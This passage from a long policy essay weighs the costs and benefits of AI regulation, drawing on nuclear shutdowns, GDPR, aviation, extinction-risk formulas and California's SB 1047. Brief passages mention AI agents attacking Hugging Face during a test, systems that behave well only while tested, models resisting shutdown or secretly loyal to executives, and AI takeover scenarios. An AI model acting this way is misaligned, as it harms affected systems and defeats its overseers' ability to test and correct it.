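Hard coal replaced more than half of the missing nuclear power and caused about 900 of the 1,140 extra deaths. Jarvis and colleagues estimate the total cost at $12 billion a year, far more than even the largest estimates of what Germany saved by reducing accident risk and nuclear waste. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the cost of the extra pollution at $8.7 billion. That is nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists place on a life.

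The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Another analysis, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the policy. That is fewer than 500 a year over the twelve years it took to close all seventeen reactors. Deschenes (2022) admits in *Out of phase* that the benefits of a phase-out are hard to quantify. But they would have to be very large to change the conclusion, and the studies all found that the policy caused deaths.

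Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population.

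A 2020 Cato Institute brief based on this study compares the cold-weather deaths with those from the accident. It cites projections of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. The cold-weather deaths in the 21 cities fall slightly short of that total. They exceed it only if people in the rest of Japan died at the same rate, which would bring the number to about 4,600. This is plausible, though the rest of the country has a different climate and an older population. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also came from a safety measure, the evacuation.

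These studies are about shutdowns, so they are more relevant to a ban or a pause than to safety standards. Critics of nuclear regulation also blame standards for making reactors so expensive that utilities built coal plants instead. American construction costs did rise steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, especially for reactors that were unfinished when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to new rules. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only part of the reason.

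The effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of bad management, because a new rule during construction can leave hundreds of workers waiting for a revised design. South Korea built similar reactors over several decades without the same rise in costs, partly by repeating standard designs. That suggests rules that keep changing may do more damage than strict but stable ones. An AI agency would find it hard to keep its rules stable, because the models change every few months.

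Any comparison with AI also depends on what would replace the banned technology. Germany burned more coal, which kills people every year in ways doctors understand well. If a government stopped companies from training more capable models, people would keep using existing ones. The main harm would be delayed benefits, such as medicines that a better model would have helped discover. Deaths caused by those delays would be just as real, but nobody can estimate them from hourly power plant records.

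### Online data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It is a closer comparison in one respect, since it governs software companies. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

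A week after the law took effect, the sites' use of suppliers had dropped by 15%, and the market had become 17% more concentrated. Sites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher.

The recovery may not mean that the harm to competition was temporary. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Sites' use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the GDPR. They rely most on the sudden change in the first week, which a gradual trend can't explain.

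They suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because it looks less likely to get the site into legal trouble. The same could happen with AI even if a compute threshold exempts small developers from the law. A hospital that is liable for its AI system's mistakes might buy from OpenAI rather than a start-up because OpenAI can point to audits and a large legal department.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became successful fell nearly as much, which makes sense if developers can't tell in advance which apps people will like. The researchers used an economic model to estimate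 that consumers' gains from apps would be 32% lower in the long run.

Two researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. More than 100,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, had about the same number of apps in the first and second quarters of 2018. The objection is serious because Apple's store comes closest to showing the law's effect without Google's purge.

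The GDPR probably did remove some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had left the business, and it doesn't show that the law removed a third of all apps. The estimate of a 32% loss to consumers is based on the fall in new apps, which Google's stricter reviews may partly explain.

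The GDPR also applies to small developers, while laws like SB 53 impose their main duties only on a few large companies. So the app study is better evidence against a broad AI law than against a narrow one.

### Aviation

Aviation shows that an industry can grow under strict rules. In the 1920s American aviation companies wanted federal safety regulation because they thought passengers would not trust aeroplanes without it, and Congress passed the first such law in 1926. Airlines worldwide carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

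Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, and nobody knows how large the industry would be under looser rules. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so the industry isn't an example of open competition. Still, aviation's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that requiring approval ruins a technology.

Ball pointed out in the debate that the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extend to a plane maker's suppliers. A company that makes turbine blades may have to show how information about risks moves through the business and who is responsible for it. AI regulators could copy this requirement without knowing how to prove a model safe. Doing so would resemble Ball's preference for regulating companies rather than models.

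The FAA also shows how approval can fail. It let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet while Boeing corrected the design. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

### What carries over to AI

Grounding the fleet worked because the remaining planes stayed on the ground. A company can likewise recall a medicine or switch off a closed model, so for harms like fraud or bad medical advice, a government can let companies release a model, watch what happens and tighten the rules later. It can't do this if the weights are public, or if a system is capable enough to resist being switched off.

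Safety is also much easier to measure in the older industries. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Frontier models have no figure equivalent to the nuclear limit of one meltdown per reactor in 10,000 years. Across the world's 400 or so reactors, that limit would mean one meltdown every 25 years, which a society can survive.

Laws about AI safety may therefore have more in common with the GDPR than with aviation rules. Johnson and colleagues note that privacy compliance has many dimensions and can be subjective or hard to observe, unlike a car's emissions. In their study, regulators were slow to enforce the law and the industry settled on its own idea of compliance. Something similar could happen if an AI law requires "reasonable" precautions and officials can't say what those are.

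A medicine also has a stated purpose, so the FDA can judge whether its benefits for that purpose exceed its harms. The agency already handles AI this way in medical devices. It had approved more than 800 that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for taking approval of frontier models seriously. Each device has a particular medical use, whereas a regulator of a general-purpose model would have to weigh benefits and harms from unrelated uses, such as homework help and hacking.

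Even the FDA's categories have gaps. Ball mentioned a company that released genetically engineered bacteria to prevent tooth decay without the agency's approval, because the law classed them as a probiotic. He said the bacteria stay in the mouth for life and spread by kissing. Tegmark still expects an approval system to improve AI companies' incentives. He argues that drug companies spend far more on safety than the roughly 1% he attributes to AI companies, and that the first company to meet the standard makes a lot of money.

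An approval system modelled on the one for medicines could still check AI too late. An untested drug harms nobody while it is stored in a laboratory, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in December 2026, would therefore require independent safety tests both before anyone uses a dangerous system and before its release. It would ban the most dangerous systems.

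### Learning from mistakes or acting first

Tegmark accepts that people usually learn to regulate a technology by making mistakes with it. They used fire long before they had fire codes. He thinks this is still the right approach for most AI, including driverless cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he argues that as technology gets more powerful, a single mistake eventually does more damage than a society can bear. He thinks hydrogen bombs are past that point, which is why governments restrict their sale without waiting for a private owner to set one off. He places superintelligence even further past it because it could kill everyone, while some people would survive a nuclear war.

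Ball replies that good standards come from experience, at the end of a long process in which companies build the technology, courts deal with the first harms, the industry gradually agrees on what works, and governments then write that into law. He says standards from "the ivory tower or the regulator's conference room" tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He also thinks people who set out to imagine risks overstate them, because they forget that society adapts. Someone who saw today's AI tools five years earlier, he says, would have predicted that no software engineers would be left.

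Ball expected standards for general AI models to take a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrived, Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." His position is consistent if superintelligence is unlikely to be dangerous, as he believes, but it gives no protection if he is wrong. Tegmark may be right that waiting is too dangerous, but he may still be unable to say what a regulator should measure. *Certified Safe* concedes part of Ball's point by recommending several preparatory steps before any regulator applies an approval system to frontier models.

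Governments may still restrict AI before they have laws written for it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that officials who lack a suitable law will stretch laws written for other industries, which is less transparent and stable than regulation by a proper agency. If they are right, waiting for experience before writing AI laws can also produce bad regulation.

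People can learn about some of a technology's dangers before a disaster. Drug companies give a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds, then to thousands, so that an unexpected harm injures as few people as possible. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence, and the industry learns from them without waiting for a crash. AI companies could release models in stages and report their own near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face. That would give Ball's process evidence sooner than lawsuits would. It would not be enough for Tegmark, because a system that can detect when people are testing it might behave well at every stage until it no longer has to.

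## Are these costs small next to extinction?

Many supporters of strict AI rules accept that regulation can delay medicines and protect large companies, but think such costs hardly matter if AI might kill everyone. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their view suggests a reply to the comparative claim with three premises:

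1. Extinction would be incomparably worse than a monopoly or slower growth.
2. Nobody can undo extinction, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law.
3. The rule makes extinction less likely.

If all three are true, the rule is worth its costs even when they are large.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the statement the day it appeared. They argued that people misusing AI could do the same kinds of harm much sooner than an AI acting alone, and that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that would increase their own power. They also thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. That last point is weaker now, since Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year.

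### The comparison as a formula

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the rule, r the fraction of that chance the rule removes, and A the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let q be the amount the rule adds to the chance of a lasting tyranny, T the loss from that tyranny, and C the ordinary costs, such as delayed products. The rule is worth having if:

r × p × A > q × T + C

Suppose a licensing law removes a tenth of the risk, a lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe, and the ordinary costs are zero. Then A and T cancel out, and the law is worth having if q is less than a tenth of p.

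In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball put p at about 0.01% and Tegmark put it above 90% without something like an FDA for AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, falls between them. He sees a greater than 10% chance of AI causing extinction within a decade, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). The table shows how many percentage points the law could add to the chance of tyranny before it failed.

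| Estimate of p | Limit if tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe | Limit if tyranny is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball) | 0.001 points | 0.01 points |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 1 point | 10 points |
| 90% (Tegmark) | 9 points | 90 points |

Nobody could detect a change of 0.001 points in the chance of tyranny, so anyone who shares Ball's estimate will reject a licensing law that carries even a slight political danger. The decision depends on both p and the size of that danger. If Ball raised his estimate to 40% but believed that licensing added five points to the chance of tyranny, he would still reject the law, because the limit would be four points.

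The two estimates also describe different events. Ball's covers only takeovers that kill large numbers of people, while Tegmark's covers any loss of control, and he said losing control could conceivably turn out well. If losing control led to extinction half the time, Tegmark's 90% would become a 45% chance of extinction, and the limit would fall from 9 points to 4.5.

But r = 10% is probably much too low for Tegmark. He called himself "quite optimistic" because he expects governments to regulate. If he thought his licensing scheme would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, it would be worth having as long as it raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by less than 80 percentage points.

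### When the other catastrophe is permanent too

The first premise compares extinction with monopoly and slower growth, but Howard and Ball are mainly worried about tyranny. Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes any outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would probably qualify. Someone who supports AI rules because they think existential catastrophes matter more than anything else therefore can't treat permanent tyranny as an ordinary drawback.

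Caplan guesses that the chance of a totalitarian world government lasting a thousand years is 0.1% if countries stay independent and 25% if only one is left, so a treaty that created a single world government would add about 25 percentage points. If T equals A, the treaty would have to remove more than a quarter of the AI risk to be worthwhile, even with Tegmark's estimate of p. But most proposed rules would not come close to creating a world government, and a thousand years of totalitarianism would eventually end, unlike extinction.

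Whether T equals A is a moral question as well as a factual one. People under a tyranny may still have friendships, children and some hope of escape, which would make tyranny better than extinction. But a regime that tortured a large population for centuries could be worse.

Tyranny can also arise without safety rules, through a coup or a company's control of the best models. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. A safety rule could make tyranny less likely, for instance by having inspectors check whether a model is secretly loyal to its company's chief executive. In that case q would be negative, and the fear of tyranny would be a reason to support the rule.

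### Rules that make AI less safe

If a rule raises the risk it is meant to lower, r is negative and the third premise is false. The extinction argument then counts against the rule, because the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason not to make it more likely.

Howard gives two ways this could happen. If one organisation controls the most powerful AI, everyone else lacks equally good tools to defend themselves, and a fight over that organisation could lead to the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent. Ball thinks an approval regime might be "worse for safety" because such regimes lock in the assumptions of the people who write them. Suppose a law required tests of whether a chatbot can explain how to make a virus. Companies might still be assigning their best safety staff to those tests years later, when swarms of agents that break into computers had become the greater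 danger.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They object to nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including licensing and bans on open models. If most products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Under nonproliferation, only researchers at a few companies would have the access that thorough safety research requires. Governments that relied on keeping AI scarce might also neglect other defences, so a leak of a model's weights would do more damage.

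Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such measures usually "increase the very risks they are intended to defend against". They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that nonproliferation can keep a dangerous capability from the public for at most a few months. They accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it to prepare.

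Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire:

- Research could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security could shift work to the military, where outsiders see less of it.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends.
- If governments paused too early and nothing seemed to come of it, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

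Better drafting could remove some of these dangers, for example by making a treaty cover military projects. But to prevent the sudden jump, the treaty would also have to restrict research on algorithms. That would give officials power over what scientists may study, which raises q.

All these mechanisms are plausible, but none of these writers measures how large the effects would be. The attack on Hugging Face is one real example of safety measures hindering a defender, but the filters that blocked its investigators were put in place by the AI companies and not required by law. The mechanisms also mostly concern licensing, bans and pauses, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider transparency helpful whatever AI turns out to be.

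A rule can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Narayanan and Kapoor think this conflict is unavoidable, because central control might help contain a superintelligence, while wide access helps people defend themselves against human attackers. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 2% and the chance of somebody causing a catastrophe with AI is 5%. A rule that cuts the first and raises the second by a tenth each increases the total from 7% to 7.3%. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, the same rule would reduce the total from 25% to 23.5%.

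The case for resilience is also weaker if AI changes the world quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If hospitals need ten years to replace insecure software, a defence that depends on replacing it would give them little protection in the meantime.

### The lives lost to delay

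The ordinary costs include deaths, because a rule that postpones a cure lets people die who could have been saved. Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in 2003. He supposed that humanity might one day settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each of ten trillion stars. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second of delay.

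Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so someone who wants the largest number of good lives should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, the reduction of 0.001 percentage points on Ball's estimate would justify a delay of 10,000 years. On this ethical view C hardly matters, but T still does, because a permanent tyranny could also ruin that future.

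The calculation depends on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, speed matters much more. Bostrom takes this view in a 2026 paper and counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people already die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

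He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about one person in 1,400 would die each year, so life expectancy would be 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, people alive today gain expected years of life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97%. But this compares launching immediately with never launching, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

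Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and k the rate at which research reduces that risk. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting a year costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying, so it is worthwhile only while the risk of launching is falling fast enough to make up for that. The formula gives these waits:

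| Risk of launching today | Best wait if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best wait if research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 14.9 years | 4.7 years |

If research cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year, the longer waits end when the risk is still about 19%. Few people who care about anyone born later would accept that risk.

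In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release. This fits Ball's point that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. But it also gives Ball a reason to want some authority ready to impose a pause at that stage, because a company with close competitors may not pause voluntarily.

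In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote its calculations as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would defend the person-affecting view only as a possible part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one.

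When deaths from delay are added to the original formula, the result depends heavily on p. According to Gould and Bostock, a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, during which about 21 million people, or 0.27% of the world's eight billion, would die. If the rule removes a tenth of the extinction risk, it saves more lives than the delay loses when p is above about 2.7%. So the rule is clearly worth having on Hubinger's or Tegmark's estimate, if it has no other large drawbacks, but not on Ball's.

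The real break-even point is probably lower for anyone who accepts the 126 days. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, but new medicines would still take time to test and manufacture. Counting future generations would lower the break-even point much further.

### Repealing a law

The second premise is that people can correct bad regulation. Tegmark told Ball that once a superintelligence has taken over, it will be too late to regulate it. Howard answers that a bad AI law might also be impossible to undo, because the people who profit from it would defend it. He compares this to leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades even though its inventor had suffered lead poisoning. But the example counts more against Howard's argument than for it, because leaded petrol was a harmful product and safer alternatives arrived only when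 legislators stepped in.

The US government has given up some of the powers it adopted in response to new technologies and kept others. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to justify government surveillance powers that have lasted much longer. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

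These examples suggest that a reporting requirement is fairly easy to remove, while an agency with surveillance powers and a large staff is much harder to abolish. Ball praises the American system for making new laws difficult to pass, but the same obstacles make old laws difficult to repeal.

A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each year officials could find another reason to wait. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks competition would usually prevent such delay, so the danger is greatest if one international body controls the timing.

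Legislators can reduce the danger with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire after a set period, such as five years, unless they renew it. Supporters then have to show that the rule still makes sense, and a bad rule lapses if legislators can't agree on what to do. A sunset clause offers little protection against rulers who ignore the legislature, and it can't bring back people who died waiting for a medicine. Still, most bad laws leave survivors who can change them, so the second premise is sound for nearly every rule except one that leads to lasting tyranny.

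### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Liability avoids many of these problems because it needs no licensing agency and leaves companies free to release models. Ball notes that OpenAI and Google already face lawsuits over physical harm involving chatbots, and he expects the companies to lose some of them. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

This reason gets weaker when the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world produces in a year. The expected damage to society is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the entire risk, even though society would benefit by 50 times that amount.

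Ball concedes this, calling such extreme risks a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability. Tegmark gave the example of a small research group whose experiments start a pandemic. A court could order the group to pay for millions of deaths, but neither it nor its university would have the money. That is one reason governments require approval for some dangerous biological research before it begins.

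Compulsory insurance would help with somewhat smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had money and courts still existed. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might be such a case. A court would have to estimate how close the agents had come to causing far worse harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm at all.

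Ball would therefore add rules at physical chokepoints, such as screening DNA orders. Screening could prevent some engineered pandemics without giving anyone control over AI, so its q is close to zero. It would do little to stop a takeover, but Ball considers one so unlikely that he accepts this limitation.

### Acting on numbers nobody can check

Tegmark's estimate of p is 9,000 times Ball's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards.

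Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions, with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already fixed, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. Research might likewise show that the assumptions behind an AI takeover are false. Until the question is settled, they think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that would be useful whichever side is right, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

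Their objection is a good reason to distrust any precise answer from the formula. But governments have to decide before the research is finished, and doing nothing also relies on a guess about p. The formula can still show what someone must believe to reject a policy. If they put p at 10% and expect licensing to remove a tenth of it, licensing lowers the risk by one percentage point. To reject it, they must expect it to raise the risk of tyranny by more than that, or to have other drawbacks of similar size.

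A transparency law passes this check even on Ball's estimate. Suppose it removes 1% of a 0.01% chance that everyone dies. That is one chance in a million of saving eight billion people, or 8,000 lives on average. If the law cost companies a total of $100 million, it would cost $12,500 per life saved, far less than governments routinely pay for safety. The law would also add almost no danger of tyranny, so a person can think Tegmark's fears are wildly exaggerated and still support it, as Ball did with SB 53.

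## What SB 1047 required and what its critics predicted

California's SB 1047 would have required more of developers than a transparency law does, but it would not have made them wait for a licence. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener amended it several times before the veto, so a criticism that was accurate in July could be out of date by September.

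### Who had to comply

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the dollar amount could rise only with inflation.

Wiener added the $100 million cost test in June, which annoyed some supporters. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz cites an estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered some models above its own compute threshold, and it would have excluded more as computing got cheaper.

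A company that fine-tuned someone else's model counted as a developer only if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open model would have had no safety duties under the bill. The bill did not cover Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model Meta had published by then, because Meta had trained it with less than 10^26 operations. If Meta later published a model large enough for the bill to cover, the start-up could fine-tune it and still have no safety duties, because it spent less than $10 million.

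A start-up that spends $12 million fine-tuning the same covered model exceeds the cost threshold but probably not the compute threshold. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, $12 million buys about 1.7 × 10^25, a little over half the compute threshold. The start-up would take on a developer's full duties only if the price of 10^26 operations fell to $40 million or less, or if the agency lowered the fine-tuning threshold in 2027 or later.

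Meta would keep some responsibility for what both start-ups made, because the original developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model, did not cause a catastrophe. The definition, read literally, includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it would exclude the $2 million version. That looks like a drafting error, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative.

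### What developers had to do

The safety duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Casualties or damage on the same scale also counted if a model caused them by acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other, similarly serious harms. But a developer was not responsible if its model only gave out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

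Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer chose the details but had to follow the protocol and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous information removed.

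Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to test it and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not go ahead if there was an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm. No official had to approve the release, though the state's attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

Each year from 2026, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had complied, and a senior officer would sign a statement to the attorney general. The developer would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. Employees could warn the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a dangerous model even if nobody had broken the law, and the company could not punish them for it.

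If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages, which would be far larger after a catastrophe.

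CalCompute, a public computing cluster, was the part of the bill that nearly everyone liked. But the final bill only set up a group to plan the cluster and report to the legislature, and even that depended on later funding. A coalition of opponents accurately complained in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study".

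### What the critics predicted

Jeremy Howard, among the first to object, warned in April 2024 that the bill would stifle open-source AI and make people less safe. In June the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that year that such liability would end the distribution of open models and kill academic research and start-ups. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their software.

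Companies and politicians joined the criticism over the summer. Fortune (2024) reported on 2 July that Meta had written to lawmakers, saying the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" that start-ups use and make AI less safe. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), made the most detailed attack in a 14-page letter to Wiener. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist with her own start-up, spoke up for universities and small companies in an opinion piece for Fortune. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also wrote to Wiener. After he amended the bill, she joined her colleague Anna Eshoo in a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024). OpenAI's letter came two days later, and PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes its warnings.

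| Prediction | Who made it, in 2024 | Did it match the bill at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups would suffer | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August; Li, 6 August | Mostly not, but their exemption was insecure |
| Developers would stop releasing open models | Howard, April; Ng and LeCun, June; Lofgren, 7 August | Partly, for the largest models |
| Developers could go to jail | Y Combinator, June; Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Only for deliberately false statements |
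| Academic research would suffer | LeCun, June; Li, 6 August | Not directly |
| Companies or engineers would leave California | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August; Lofgren, 7 August; OpenAI, 21 August | Doubtful, since leaving might not avoid the law |
| The United States could lose its lead | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August; Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August; OpenAI, 21 August | The text could not settle this |

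Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and start-ups also spend the money they raise on staff, failed experiments and other expenses. The firm also warned that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the developers of these three had used that much computing to train them from scratch.

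The letter was right in one respect, because a start-up that was exempt in 2024 had no guarantee of staying exempt. In early August the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and starting in 2027 a new state office could change the compute threshold.

Lofgren's argument about open models was the critics' strongest. She wrote that small companies have advanced models because large ones publish them, and that a large company will naturally stop publishing them if it might have to pay for other people's misuse. The bill also required developers to consider in their tests that somebody might remove a model's safeguards, so a company with a very capable model would have had good reason to hesitate before releasing it openly. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them.

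Her argument about "kill switches" is less convincing. She thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. Thousands of companies had already built products on GPT-4, which OpenAI can turn off at any time.

No university was spending $100 million to train a model, so the danger to academic research was also indirect and depended on whether large companies would stop publishing model weights.

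Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies would leave California, citing the state's rank of ninth in new technology businesses in 2023 and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren that people had wrongly predicted the same thing about California's privacy law. He added that the duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving its offices to Texas would not help. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill never mentioned doing business in the state, and expected courts to let companies escape the duties by moving. If Wiener was right about the law's reach, a company would also have had to give up its Californian customers to escape them.

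### The August amendments

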